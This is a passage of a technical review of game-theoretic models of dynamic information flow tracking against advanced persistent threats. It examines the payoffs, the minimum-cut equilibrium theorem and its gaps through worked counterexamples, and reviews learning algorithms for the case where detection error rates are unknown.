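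The rule can also reward an attacker that has quit. The game continues as long as any benign flow remains, and if the defender then condemns one, the formulas give the attacker its full reward, even though nobody has reached the data. The single-flow game avoids this by ending as soon as the attacker quits, and it gives the defender the same reward as for a capture. In the game with $W$ flows, the defender gets nothing for deterring an attacker, so it would rather catch one, as in the one-round inspection game.

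Moothedath and colleagues make some slips in writing the payoffs. Their list of payoffs at the end of the game omits the attacker's reward for reaching a destination and the defender's loss from a false alarm, though their overall formulas include both. The 2024 version has the same omission. Their cost term also sums inspection costs over every possible state without weighting each state by the probability that play reaches it. The weighted version, used here for $K$, follows from their definition of a payoff as an expected total.

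This weighting affects how far the game is from zero-sum. With the test values, the rewards and losses cancel, leaving $U_A + U_D = -K$. In the 2018 test game, the defence cost depended only on the defender's strategy, so the game had the same equilibria as a zero-sum one. In the 2020 game, the attacker also influences the cost. If the defender inspects the malicious flow at every step and each inspection costs 10, the defence cost against an attacker who gets through is 30 on a route with three checks and 60 on a route with six. The attacker doesn't gain from this spending, so adding it to the attacker's payoff could change which route it prefers. With the unweighted cost term, the attacker would not influence the cost, and the test game would again be equivalent to a zero-sum one.

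### Who sees what

Both players see where all the tagged flows are, but only the attacker knows which one is malicious. Neither sees the other's strategy. The defender remembers its own inspections and the attacker its own moves, so if $d_t$ and $a_t$ are their actions at time $t$, their information is

$$Y_t = (s_0, d_0, s_1, d_1, \ldots, s_t), \qquad Z_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t).$$

Strategies may depend on this whole history. The two lists look alike, and the notation omits the main asymmetry. A defender who saw $s_t$, which lists the malicious flow first, would know which flow to inspect. The states in $Y_t$ must therefore stand for the positions alone.

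Moothedath and colleagues call the state observable because both sides see these positions. But the defender observes only part of the state in the usual sense, while the attacker observes all of it. Hespanha and Prandini define the state as all the information needed to describe how the game will develop once the players' decision rules are known. This includes which flow is malicious, because that determines whether a flow moves according to the attacker's plan or at random, and whether an inspection of it errs with probability $FN$ or $FP$. Renault's *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information* studies zero-sum games with a similar imbalance, where only one player learns the current state and both see each other's actions.

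The distinction matters because the defender can learn from what it has seen. In the example, it starts by giving each flow a probability of 1/3 of being malicious. After the inspection at time 3 clears benign flow 1, Bayes' rule lowers that flow's probability to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.99 + 0.99} \approx 9\%,$$

and raises the other two to about 45% each. If the attacker would never quit, the flow that drops out at time 4 must be benign. Ignoring what the other moves reveal, the flow at the second domain controller is now malicious with a probability of about 83%. A defender who looked only at the current positions would miss this.

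The defender can also learn from how the flows move. Suppose all three flows are at similar forks, where a benign flow goes left 10% of the time and the malicious flow goes left half the time. If the defender initially suspected each flow equally and exactly one goes left, the probability that it is malicious is about 82%.

The starting probability of $1/W$ is a strong assumption. The defender knows that exactly one tagged flow is malicious, whereas in an ordinary network malicious flows are rare and there may be no intruder at all. With $W = 3$ and the error rates above, a flow that fails inspection has about a 98% chance of being malicious, compared with 7% when one flow in 1,000 is malicious. The game therefore suits an investigation after a reliable tip-off much better than routine monitoring.

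The defender may know even more, because the malicious flow always starts at an entry point. If the defender can follow each flow from turn to turn, it can rule out any flow that it first saw elsewhere. The group's test has three flows, which start at different nodes, but only two entry points. At least one flow must therefore start elsewhere, so at most two could be malicious. The probability of $1/W$ is right only if all the flows start at entry points.

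With $W = 1$, as in one of the tests, the only flow is malicious, so there is no hidden identity and there are no false alarms. Both players then know the full state, and since they take turns in a game of limited length, they can solve it backwards from the destination without randomising. The purpose of an inspection is also less clear, because the defender already knows the flow is malicious. $FN$ then makes more sense as the chance that an attempt to stop the flow fails.

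### How long the game lasts and how large it gets

In each round, every flow still in play moves to another node or drops out. If the graph has no cycles, a flow cannot return to a node it has left, so it makes at most $N-1$ moves before dropping out. Each round has two turns, so the game ends within $N$ rounds, or $2N$ turns, of the flows' arrival. The limit is 34 turns for 17 nodes and 598 turns for 299 nodes.

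The preprint's proof instead counts only the attacker's moves and argues that a stealthy attacker won't move in cycles. But if the attacker quits, play continues until the benign flows have dropped out, and those flows can move in cycles. The 2024 version closes this gap by assuming that the graph has no cycles. It also lowers the limit to $2(N-1)$, which covers the attacker's longest route but can be one round too short when the attacker quits and a benign flow visits every node before dropping out.

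A fixed limit keeps the total payoff finite, so the game needs no discount factor. Moothedath and colleagues' formula adds up the payoffs, which makes this a total-payoff game, although they call it an average-reward game. The limit also means that Hespanha and Prandini's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, even though the defender sees only part of the state.

The number of states grows roughly as $N^W$. To show this, Moothedath and colleagues count the ways of choosing $W$ different entries from the $N$ nodes and the mark $\tau$:

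$$\binom{N+1}{W}.$$

For three flows, this gives 816 combinations at $N = 17$, the size of the pruned graph in their test, and 4,455,100 at $N = 299$, the size before pruning. A fourth flow raises the second figure to about 331 million. On a graph of 132,000 nodes, like the raw graph behind the multi-stage test, three flows would have about 380 trillion combinations.

These figures undercount the states because they leave out which flow is at which node. Distinguishing the flows multiplies the count by six when there are three flows, and recording whose turn it is doubles it. States in which some flows have dropped out add a little more. None of this changes the rate of growth for a fixed $W$.

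The count also assumes that no two flows are ever at the same node. The researchers assume this because RAIN records at most one system call for each process or file at any moment. But the movement rules don't prevent an attacker and a benign flow from choosing the same neighbour. If both flows did so, the defender's action, which specifies only a node, would not identify which flow it applied to.

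Almost all of this growth comes from the benign flows. The single-flow game has only $N+4$ states, or 303 for the graph with 299 nodes. A modern computer could work through a few million states, but that would not solve the game, because the defender's best action depends on the history as well as the current positions. Moothedath and colleagues avoid going through the states by linking the equilibrium to a minimum cut.

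### How realistic the assumptions are

Real information-flow graphs have cycles. A program that reads a file and later writes to it creates one. According to *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018), it is impossible in practice to represent a changing process or file as a single node and keep the graph free of cycles. Moothedath and colleagues therefore rely on node versioning, citing *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* by Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2018).

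Versioning gives an object a new node when it changes. According to *Prov2vec* (2023), this is necessary when data arrives at a node that has already sent data out, because adding an edge to the same node would suggest that the new data could have influenced the earlier output. In the finance manager example, suppose the browser reads file 1, sends something to the attackers' site and then reads file 2. The second read goes to a new version of the browser, so the graph shows that file 2 could not have been part of the transfer. Versioned graphs are still in use, for example in *vCause* (2026), a system for auditing computers through the cloud.

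So the assumption is legitimate, but $N$ now counts versions instead of objects. If each of 17 objects has ten versions, $N$ is 170, and the number of combinations for three flows rises from 816 to 818,805. A live system also keeps creating versions, so the complete graph exists only after the event. Moothedath and colleagues describe flow tracking as a tool for analysing logs after an attack, but the defender in their game stops flows before they arrive, and the attacker responds to the defender's strategy. Neither is possible in a finished log. The game makes more sense as a way to plan traps for a future attack that resembles a recorded one.

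In the game, the attacker has to move or quit on every turn, so it can't wait for the defender to lose interest or run out of money. Waiting is one of the main tactics of real APTs. One BRICKSTORM backdoor, for example, stayed silent until a date months ahead.

The game also reduces an intrusion to a single malicious flow. The BRICKSTORM intruders copied account databases, took cryptographic keys and installed a backdoor, and these actions would probably appear as several flows with different destinations. In the game, catching the one malicious flow ends the attack, so a defender who caught the flow carrying the keys would get the full reward while the backdoor stayed in place. The 2024 version leaves the case of several malicious flows to future work.

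Knowing the error rates may be the hardest condition to meet. The game uses one $FN$ and one $FP$ for the whole system, on the assumption that researchers can measure them. In the single-flow game, Moothedath and colleagues let the rates differ between nodes and concede that they are often unknown, because APTs tailor their attacks to evade standard defences. A wrong value would make the defender misjudge the risk. If $FN$ is really 0.6 instead of 0.2, the chance that the flow that passed inspection at time 3 is malicious rises from 9% to 23%.

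The defender can also inspect a flow again after clearing it, with the same chance of an error each time. Five inspections with $FN = 0.2$ would miss the attacker about once in 3,000 attacks. As with several traps in a row, this holds only if the errors are independent.

Finally, the defender needs to know how benign flows behave. Logs of normal operation give a reliable estimate only if they contain no intruder activity, but the BRICKSTORM group was in its victim's network for almost seventeen months. With logs from such a period, the defender would count the attacker's movements as normal behaviour. In the example with the forks, suppose this led the defender to believe that benign flows go left 30% of the time instead of 10%. The defender would then give the flow that went left a 54% probability of being malicious, when the correct figure is 82%.

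## The equilibrium of the 2020 model and the minimum cut

The nonlinear program the group used in 2019 could stop before reaching an equilibrium. For the game with $W$ flows, Moothedath and colleagues replace it with a much simpler calculation, arguing that the defender only needs to find a minimum cut of the information-flow graph. Standard algorithms do this quickly and reliably.

Because the game has a time limit, Hespanha and Prandini's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in strategies that can depend on everything a player has seen. The minimum-cut proof, however, uses one fixed inspection probability for each node. The guaranteed equilibrium need not have this form, because a defender who remembers which flows it has already cleared may want to inspect the same node at different rates.

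### What the theorem claims

Let $r$ be the number of nodes in the minimum cut. According to the theorem, every Nash equilibrium has these properties:

- The defender inspects only at the nodes of a minimum cut, with the same probability $\theta$ at each.
- Every path the attacker uses crosses exactly one of those nodes.
- The inspection probability is

$$\theta = \frac{1}{\min(W, r)}.$$

With ten tagged flows and four cut nodes, $\theta$ is 1/4. In the finance manager's graph, the browser is the only cut node, so $\theta$ is 1 and the defender inspects every time. A graph can have several minimum cuts, and Moothedath and colleagues conclude that the game may then have several equilibria.

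A small graph shows how the theorem works. It has two entry points, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and one target, $t$. The attacker can take three paths:

- $e_1 \to a \to c \to t$
- $e_1 \to b \to d \to t$
- $e_2 \to b \to d \to t$

An inspection costs 2 at $a$, 6 at $b$, 5 at $c$ and 3 at $d$. The defender cannot inspect at the entry points or the target. To cover every path it needs one node from the pair $a$, $c$ and one from the pair $b$, $d$:

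| Cut | Total cost |
|---|---|
| $a$, $d$ | 5 |
| $a$, $b$ | 8 |
| $c$, $d$ | 8 |
| $b$, $c$ | 11 |

The minimum cut is $\{a, d\}$. Suppose there are two tagged flows, with $FN = 0.2$ and $FP = 0$, and each side gains or loses 10. Then $\theta = 1/2$, and the defender catches the attacker with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The attacker's payoff is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$, and the defender's is $-2$ before inspection costs.

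### Turning nodes into edges

Listing every cut is impractical in a large graph. The standard algorithms are fast, but they find a minimum cut made of edges, whereas the defender needs one made of nodes. Moothedath and colleagues therefore split each node into an entrance and an exit, joined by a new edge whose capacity is the cost of inspecting that node. They give the original edges infinite capacity, so a minimum cut never includes them. They also connect a source to all the entry points, and all the destinations to a sink.

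In the small graph, the edge inside $a$ has capacity 2 and the edge inside $d$ has capacity 3. If water is pumped from source to sink, two units can pass through $a$ and $c$ and three through $b$ and $d$, for a total of five. All this water has to cross every cut, so no cut can have a capacity below five. The cut $\{a, d\}$ has a capacity of exactly five, so it is the minimum cut.

The group's test graph has 299 nodes and 6,398 edges before pruning. After splitting, it has 600 nodes and 6,700 edges, far fewer than the millions of position combinations in the game.

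Moothedath and colleagues also give the entry points and destinations finite capacities, which needs correcting. If the target in the small graph had a cost of 1, the algorithm would return the target alone as the minimum cut, but the game is over by the time the malicious flow reaches it. Giving the entry points and destinations infinite capacity fixes this, provided that no entry point leads directly to a destination.

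### The proof, step by step

The first lemma shows that if the defender inspects only at the nodes of a minimum cut, an attacker whose path crosses two of these nodes can switch to a path that crosses only one, with less risk and the same reward. Such a path exists because each node in the cut must lie on some path that avoids the others. Otherwise, the defender could remove that node and have a smaller cut.

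This lemma assumes that the attacker's route doesn't affect the chance of a false alarm, but it can, because a false alarm ends the game in the attacker's favour. Suppose $FP$ is 0.1 in the small graph and the malicious flow goes through $b$ and $d$ while a benign flow goes through $a$ and $c$. The defender may condemn the benign flow at $a$ before the malicious flow reaches $d$. This possibility raises the attacker's payoff from 2 to 2.4, so the attacker prefers the later cut node.

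The second lemma, which concerns the defender, assumes that the probabilities of catching the attacker and of raising a false alarm are each the same in every possible course of play. The defender can then improve its payoff only by reducing its inspection costs. Inspecting at one node on each path costs less than spreading the inspections over two. For example, to inspect a flow at least once with probability 0.5, the defender needs a probability of 0.5 at one node, or about 0.29 at each of two nodes, a total of about 0.59. In the third lemma, the cheapest set of nodes covering all paths is, by definition, a minimum cut.

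These two lemmas compare only defences that meet the assumption of equal probabilities. They may identify which of these uses the fewest resources, but a best response has to do at least as well as every other defence too. The main proof is meant to close this gap by showing that the probabilities must be equal in any equilibrium. If they are, and each path has one inspected node, the inspection probability must be the same at every cut node.

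The last step determines how large $\theta$ can be. The defender can inspect only one flow per turn, and up to $\min(W, r)$ flows might be at different cut nodes at the same time. The probabilities of inspecting them cannot add to more than 1, so $\theta$ cannot exceed $1/\min(W, r)$. Moothedath and colleagues assume that catching an attacker is worth far more than an inspection costs, so the defender chooses the largest possible $\theta$.

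### Why the payoffs drop out

The formula for $\theta$ contains no payoffs or error rates, whereas in the one-round inspection game the attacker's gains and losses determined the defender's inspection rate. With the same payoffs of ±10 and $FN = 0.2$, that rate was 0.625. Here the theorem gives 0.5 because the defender supposedly has to divide its inspections between two cut nodes and cannot inspect more often.

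The group's 2018 preprint has a similar theorem for single-stage attacks with one flow and error-free inspections. Each node's capacity is the cost of a tag plus the cost of a trap. To find the probabilities, Moothedath and colleagues look for values at which switching the tag, the trap or any one rule on or off would not change the defender's payoff.

This method can give a very poor defence. Suppose the cut has one node, where a tag costs 2, a trap costs 4 and the only rule costs 1. Catching the attacker is worth 20 more to the defender than missing it. The equations give probabilities of about 0.32 for the tag, 0.16 for the trap and 0.63 for the rule. All three are on together only 3% of the time, so the defender spends 1.9 on average to gain 0.6. The defender would do better with everything off, and far better with everything on, which costs 7 and gains 20. As with the local correlated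 equilibrium, a point where no single change helps need not be a best response. The 2020 model avoids this problem by treating an inspection as one action.

### Paths the attacker does not use

The calculations below use the 2024 article's definitions but do not appear in it. They show that several steps of the proof fail in general.

The proof establishes equal detection by moving a little of the attacker's probability from one path to another, and then doing the reverse. In an equilibrium neither change can help the attacker, so both paths must be worth the same. But the attacker can only move probability away from a path it sometimes uses, so an unused path need only be no better than the others. If the attacker always goes through $a$, and the defender inspects there half the time, the attacker has no reason to change paths, whether the defender inspects at $d$ 50% or 90% of the time.

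The defender, however, does better to concentrate on $a$ if every attack goes through it, instead of treating both cut nodes equally. Moothedath and colleagues say that any distribution over paths with one cut node is optimal for the attacker. This is true of the attacker's payoff when detection is equal at the cut nodes, but most of these distributions would lead the defender to favour one node, so they cannot be part of the equilibrium in the theorem.

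False alarms cause a further problem because the proof requires the same false-alarm probability in every course of play, including those that differ only in what the benign flows do. Suppose a benign flow sometimes crosses one cut node and sometimes drops out before reaching any. The probability of a false alarm is $\theta \times FP$ in the first case and 0 in the second. These differ if $\theta$ and $FP$ are both positive, and the attacker cannot control which case occurs.

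The proof must also rule out that a higher chance of a false alarm on a path offsets a higher risk of detection there. Its argument relies on the defender's probabilities in each state adding up to at most 1, but this still allows the defender to inspect both the malicious and the benign flow more often on one path than on another, by choosing "inspect nothing" less often. For example, the defender could inspect the malicious flow with probability 0.15 and a benign one with 0.45 on the first path, and with 0.10 and 0.05 on the second. With $FN = FP = 0.2$ and the payoffs of ±10, the proof's formula makes these two paths equally good for the attacker. If $FP$ is zero, false alarms cannot offset detection, and the risk of detection must be equal on all the paths that the attacker uses.

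### When the attacker would rather quit

The attacker gets 0 if it quits and all flows eventually drop out without a false alarm. If there are no false positives, attacking is better only if

$$\theta(1-FN) < \frac{\beta_A}{\beta_A - \alpha_A},$$

where $\beta_A$ is the attacker's gain from success and $\alpha_A$ its negative payoff if caught. With payoffs of ±10, the right-hand side is 0.5. The detection probability in the small graph is 0.4, so attacking is worthwhile.

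With only one tagged flow, $\theta$ rises to 1 and the detection probability to 0.8. The attacker's expected payoff from an attack is then −6, so it quits. The same happens whenever the cut has a single node, as in the finance manager's graph. With these payoffs and $FN = 0.2$, the theorem's formula is therefore consistent with an attack only if there are at least two tagged flows and two cut nodes.

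The proof omits this possibility because it covers only complete paths from an entry point to a destination and requires their probabilities to add up to 1, which leaves no probability for quitting.

### Inspecting the same flow again

Moothedath and colleagues present repeat inspections as an advance over their 2018 model, but the proof doesn't give them their full value. For a path $\omega$, it uses the detection probability

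$$p(\omega) = \Big[1-\prod_i(1-x_i)\Big](1-FN),$$

where $x_i$ is the probability of inspecting the malicious flow at the $i$th node on the path. This can never exceed $1-FN$. But the transition rule gives every inspection a new chance of $1-FN$ to condemn the flow, so the correct formula is

$$1-\prod_i\big(1-x_i(1-FN)\big).$$

If the defender is certain to inspect the malicious flow at three nodes, the proof's formula gives a detection probability of 0.8, but the transition rule gives $1-0.2^3 = 0.992$.

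The difference can change the best defence. Suppose the small graph has a single tagged flow, which the defender has inspected at $a$ and wrongly cleared. Another inspection at $c$ has an 80% chance of turning a loss of 10 into a gain of 10, so it raises the defender's expected payoff by 16, before subtracting the inspection cost of 5. The defender should therefore inspect twice on this path, but under the theorem it inspects only at the one cut node.

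The proof's formula would be right if a malicious flow that passed one inspection always passed the later ones too. That assumption may be closer to how real inspections work, but it requires a different transition rule, because the game would have to track whether the inspection rules can recognise the attack.

### Costs and probabilities that do not add up

The proof also uses the unweighted cost term and adds up the inspection costs on all paths. With a single tagged flow and $\theta = 1$, the total in the small graph is 8, which is 2 for $a$ plus 3 for each of the two paths through $d$. The minimum cut costs 5. But the flow takes only one path, so the defender's actual cost is 2 or 3.

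In some graphs, this means that the minimum cut doesn't have the lowest inspection cost for a flow. Suppose two routes share a node with an inspection cost of 4, and each route also has its own node with a cost of 3. The minimum cut is the shared node, since the two separate nodes cost 6 together. But each flow passes through only one of the separate nodes, so inspecting it there costs 3 instead of 4.

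The minimum cut makes more sense if the defender pays to keep a trap running whether or not a malicious flow arrives. The group's tests seem closer to this case, because the cost at each node is proportional to all the traffic through it during the logging period.

The probabilities have a simpler error. If $p$ is the probability of catching the attacker and $f$ the probability of a false alarm, the proof gives the attacker a payoff of

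$$p\,\alpha_A + (1-p+f)\,\beta_A.$$

The probabilities in this formula add up to $1+f$. The term $1-p$ already includes every case in which the attacker escapes, so the formula counts false alarms twice. If the defender never inspects the malicious flow but has a 20% chance of judging a benign one malicious, the formula gives the attacker a payoff of 12, although the attacker can win at most 10.

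### Flows that reach the cut at different times

The value $\theta = 1/\min(W, r)$ protects the defender against having to inspect two flows at once, but this situation may never arise in the small graph. Suppose the malicious flow starts at one entry point and the benign flow at the other. By assumption, two flows are never at the same node, so the flow from $e_1$ must go through $a$ and $c$ while the flow from $e_2$ goes through $b$ and $d$. The flows are at $a$ and $b$ at the same time, and then at $c$ and $d$. Only one flow is at a cut node at any time, so the defender can inspect at both $a$ and $d$ with certainty.

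This gives the defender a much higher payoff after inspection costs, wherever the attacker starts:

| Malicious flow starts at | Inspecting half the time | Inspecting every time |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | −3.9 | 3.4 |
| $e_2$ | −4.5 | 1.0 |

An inspection probability of 0.5 is therefore not a best response, and the theorem's strategies are not an equilibrium of this game.

This game has no equilibrium in which the attacker always attacks. If the attacker did, the defender could get an average payoff of at least 1 by inspecting every time. To get that much in an equilibrium, the defender has to catch at least 55% of attacks, and the attacker would then do better by quitting. If benign flows never drop out early, one equilibrium is for the attacker to quit at once and for the defender to inspect only if both flows keep moving. The defender can see that a flow has dropped out, so it doesn't need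 to inspect, and both sides get 0. This contradicts the theorem's claim about every equilibrium.

The defender can do better simply by counting the flows currently at cut nodes and inspecting one of them at random. If there are $n$ such flows, it inspects each with probability $1/n$, which is never lower than the theorem's $\theta$. Detection probabilities can then differ between paths, and a defender who also uses the results of earlier inspections may do even better.

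### Where the theorem does hold

The formula can be exactly right in a more restricted game. Suppose the path to $a$ is one step longer, so that the two flows reach $a$ and $d$ on the same turn. Suppose also that inspecting anywhere else costs more than 16, the most an inspection can gain here. The defender then has one useful turn and must choose between the two flows.

If the defender inspects each of $a$ and $d$ with probability 0.5, the attacker gets 2 on either path and has no reason to change or quit. The attacker must also keep the defender indifferent. Let $y$ be the probability that the attacker goes through $a$. The defender gains $16y-2$ on average from inspecting at $a$ and $16(1-y)-3$ from inspecting at $d$. These are equal when $y = 15/32$, or about 47%. The attacker goes through $d$ slightly more often because inspecting there costs more. Both inspections are then worth 5.5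 to the defender, so neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone.

More generally, the theorem's strategies are an equilibrium under these conditions:

- Inspections never condemn benign flows.
- The tagged flows reach the cut together, with $\min(W, r)$ of them at different cut nodes.
- Inspecting at any other node or time isn't worth the cost.
- Attacking is better than quitting at the resulting detection rate.
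- The attacker spreads its attacks so that inspecting is worthwhile and equally attractive at every occupied cut node.

These conditions are sufficient, but games that don't meet them may have similar equilibria. The article's assumptions don't guarantee that the conditions hold, and the second and third will often fail in a graph with paths of different lengths.

### The minimum cut as a design rule

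A minimum cut can be a good place for traps even where the theorem fails. The best argument for this comes from a slightly different problem, in which the defender has a fixed budget instead of a cost for each inspection. *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling* (2003) describes such a game, where a network operator samples some of the packets on selected links and the intruder chooses a path to minimise the chance of detection.

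In the small graph, let the value at each node be the effort needed to inspect everything that passes through it, and suppose the defender has 2.5 units of effort. By spreading this evenly over the minimum cut, the defender can inspect half of the flows at $a$ and $d$. The same effort would cover only 31% of the flows at a cut that requires 8 units, and 23% at the one that requires 11. The minimum cut therefore allows the highest inspection rate on every path.

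The attacker's best reply follows from how the water moves through the split graph. Two of the five units went through $a$ and three through $d$, so the attacker goes through $a$ 40% of the time and through $d$ 60%. Each unit of the defender's budget can inspect at most 20% of attacks, at $a$ ($0.4/2$) or at $d$ ($0.6/3$), and less at $b$ or $c$. A budget of 2.5 can therefore inspect at most half of all attacks, which the minimum cut achieves. This is an equilibrium if the defender only wants to catch as many attackers as possible and attacking remains better than quitting. It doesn't depend on when the flows arrive, and it also holds when repeated inspections err independently.

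*Security Games in Network Flow Problems* (2016) proves a related result with the roles reversed. In its game, one player routes goods or data through a network and an attacker disrupts links. The game is equivalent to a zero-sum game and has an equilibrium in which the attacker's strategy is based on minimum cuts and the other player's on the cheapest way to send the maximum flow.

If the main limit is the number of inspections, however, the defender should look for the cut with the fewest nodes. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* studies an inspector who can watch only one link while an evader, such as a drug smuggler, tries to cross the network. If every link has the same detection probability of 0.8 and the smallest cut has $r$ links, the inspector should watch each of them with probability $1/r$, and will then catch the evader with probability $0.8/r$. This formula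 resembles the one for $\theta$, but the cost of inspection does not affect the choice of cut.

The two kinds of cut can differ a lot. Suppose every attack passes through one node with an inspection cost of 5, and then through one of four nodes with a cost of 1 each. The cheapest cut is the four nodes, with a total cost of 4. With at least four tagged flows, the theorem gives $\theta = 1/4$ and a detection probability of 0.2. Always inspecting the malicious flow at the single node would detect it with probability 0.8. With payoffs of ±10, this increase in detection is worth 12 to the defender before inspection costs, far more than the difference in cost. The theorem's proof assumes that inspection costs are small compared with the stakes, so the defender should usually prioritize a cut with few nodes.

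Finding an exact equilibrium may take too long to be practical. According to *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems* (2022), computing one is NP-hard in a related game where one player sends flow through a network and the other interrupts it within a budget. This is true even if all interruptions cost the same and the network has no cycles. A defender can instead quickly calculate both the cheapest and the smallest cut, place traps at whichever fits its budget better, and then raise the inspection rate above $\theta$ whenever few tagged flows are at the cut.

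## Computing and learning equilibria when error rates are unknown, from 2019

A defender can find a minimum cut without knowing $FN$ or $FP$, but needs both to calculate a best response or the value of a defence. Since 2019, the University of Washington group has also studied games in which neither player knows these rates and an algorithm has to find good strategies without them.

### Why the rates are hard to know

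To estimate a false-negative rate of about 0.2 to within five percentage points, a defender would have to inspect about 250 malicious flows of the same kind. Hardly any organisation has that many examples from one APT group, and a group that tailors each attack may not repeat itself. The rates also differ between nodes. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games* (Sahabandu, Moothedath and colleagues, 2020) points out that memory and processing power limit how many rules the defender can run at a node and affect whether those rules cover only system calls or every processor instruction. To estimate the rate at every node of an 18-node graph, like the one in the paper's test, the defender would need over 4,000 malicious flows. False-positive rates are easier to estimate because benign flows are plentiful.

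A defender who is wrong about the error rates inspects in the wrong places. Suppose an intruder can take either of two equally valuable targets in one move, and the defender can inspect only one of them. Inspections miss 20% of attacks on the first target and 60% on the second. The defender should inspect the second target two-thirds of the time, which catches 27% of attacks whichever target the intruder chooses. A defender who believed that both rates were 20% would inspect each target half the time. An intruder who knew the true rates would then attack the second target, and the defender would catch only 20% of attacks. The group's games assume that both sides are equally ignorant of the rates, but a real intruder may know more because it can test its tools on a copy of the defender's software.

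Shapley's method is also hard to use when the rates are unknown, because its payoff tables depend on the transition probabilities, which $FN$ and $FP$ determine in these games. A learning algorithm doesn't need the rates, because it estimates the table entries from the results of many plays. This would hardly work on a live network, where attacks are rare and the defender doesn't find out which ones it missed. The group therefore trained its algorithms on simulated or calculated results, but producing those results requires values for $FN$ and $FP$.

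### Predicting payoffs with neural networks

In 2019, Misra, Moothedath and colleagues, in *Learning Equilibria in Stochastic Information Flow Tracking Games with Partial Knowledge*, studied a nonzero-sum game with one tagged flow. At each node, the attacker chooses the next node or quits while the defender decides whether to inspect the flow. The graph has no cycles, so the game ends after a limited number of moves, and each player maximises its total payoff. The method has three steps:

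1. Generate random pairs of strategies and calculate the payoffs from each pair.
2. Train one neural network to predict the attacker's payoff from a pair of strategies, and another to predict the defender's.
3. Adjust the attacker's strategy slightly to raise its predicted payoff, then do the same for the defender, and repeat until the predictions hardly change.

The first step uses the true detection rates. Let $R_i$ be the probability that the flow reaches node $i$, $x_j$ the probability of an inspection at node $j$, $h_j$ the probability that the inspection succeeds, and $m_{ji}$ the probability that the attacker moves from $j$ to $i$. Then

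$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\,(1-x_j h_j)\,m_{ji}.$$

Misra and colleagues work through the nodes in order from the entry points, which takes very little time. But someone who knows every $h_j$ does not need to learn the game.

Small adjustments can also get stuck. An attacker who needs to make two moves in a row, and currently makes neither, gains nothing by adding only one. Misra and colleagues therefore use networks whose predicted payoff is always concave in the player's own strategy, which makes any local peak the highest point. The real payoffs are not concave, so the method looks for an equilibrium of the predictions rather than of the game. Even with concave payoffs, small alternating adjustments can circle an equilibrium without reaching it. This can happen in the first example, with the console and the key server, where each player's payoff is a straight line in its own probability and therefore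 concave.

The tests used a random graph with 50 nodes and the 12-node ScreenGrab graph. A successful attack gave the attacker 500 and the defender −500, and a capture reversed these payoffs. If the attacker quit, the defender received 400 and the attacker −400, so an attacker would quit only if the chance of capture exceeded 90%. After the algorithm stopped, the researchers randomly changed each player's strategy 100 times while keeping the other's fixed. On the random graph, two of these changes raised the attacker's real payoff and none raised the defender's. On the ScreenGrab graph, no change raised either player's real payoff.

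This is a fairly weak test, because random changes to a long list of probabilities can easily miss a better strategy. On a graph without cycles, working backwards from the target gives a player's best response, which would have shown exactly how much each player could still gain. The test game is also easier than it looks. Its rewards and losses cancel, and the inspection cost in the payoff formula depends only on the defender's strategy, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, as in the group's 2018 test.

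### Attacks that start again

In the 2020 game of Sahabandu and colleagues, a new attack begins whenever the defender catches the attacker, or the attacker quits or completes its last stage, so the game never ends. Each player maximises its average payoff per move, whereas an earlier version used discounted payoffs. Both players see the state, which consists of the current node and the stage of the attack. With 18 nodes, three stages and a starting state, there are 55 states. The defender guesses which node the attacker will enter next. A wrong guess slightly lowers the defender's payoff but never causes a false alarm that ends the game, so the only unknown rates are the false-negative rates.

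Average payoffs can jump when a strategy changes slightly, so Sahabandu and colleagues need to assume that, whatever fixed choices the players make, the game has exactly one set of states that it keeps returning to. This holds here because every attack on a graph without cycles ends after a limited number of moves and leads back to the start. The average payoff is then the same from every state, and an equilibrium exists. But the assumption also means that the model can't represent permanent harm, such as the theft of an organisation's secrets.

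Let $\rho_k$ be player $k$'s average payoff and $v_k(s)$ the advantage of being in state $s$. Against the opponent's strategy, let $r_k(s,a)$ be the expected immediate payoff of action $a$. In an equilibrium, every action satisfies

$$\rho_k + v_k(s) \geq r_k(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v_k(s'),$$

with equality for the actions that the player uses. No action can therefore do better than the player's current strategy.

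After each simulated move, the algorithm updates its estimates of these quantities and then the strategies. The state values change fastest, the averages more slowly and the strategies slowest, so the values nearly settle before the strategies change much. Training must happen offline because each side's update uses the other side's estimation errors, which a real attacker wouldn't share.

Sahabandu and colleagues' proof that the strategies converge to an equilibrium has a gap. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it raises the sum of the two players' payoffs, whereas an equilibrium depends on each player's own payoff. The proof assumes that an action that benefits one player also raises the sum.

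The one-round inspection game, repeated forever, is a counterexample, though not one from the paper. With the original payoffs, an inspection lowers the combined payoff by 5 whether or not there is an attack, so under this rule the defender would learn to stop inspecting. The attacker should then attack every time, and the defender should go back to inspecting. In a zero-sum game the combined payoff is always zero, so the rule gives no direction.

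The test used a recorded ransomware attack, whose graph had 18 nodes and 29 edges after pruning, and ran for 2.5 million moves. The average payoffs settled, and the researchers' error measure fell close to zero. This measure is the gap between the two sides of the condition above, averaged over the actions in the player's own strategy. Once the values are correct, that average is zero for any pair of strategies. The result therefore shows that the algorithm had learned the values of its strategies. It does not show that the strategies were an equilibrium, which would require checking every action separately.

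The payoffs in the test were also odd, because quitting was worse for the attacker than capture in every stage. In the first stage, for example, the attacker got −30 for quitting and −20 for being captured. An attacker would therefore never quit, even if capture were certain.

### When inspection takes time

An average per move gives a quick check and a day-long replay the same weight. *Quickest Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Sahabandu, Allen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a semi-Markov game, in which the time between moves can depend on the state and on what the players do. Suppose a quick check takes one hour and catches the intruder half the time, while a thorough one takes four hours and catches it 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, repeating the quick check catches the intruder after two hours on average, compared with 4.4 hours for the thorough check. The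 thorough check needs fewer inspections, 1.1 on average instead of 2, so a defender who counts moves would choose it even though it takes longer to catch the intruder. Hours are usually the better measure, because an intruder can do more damage the longer it stays.

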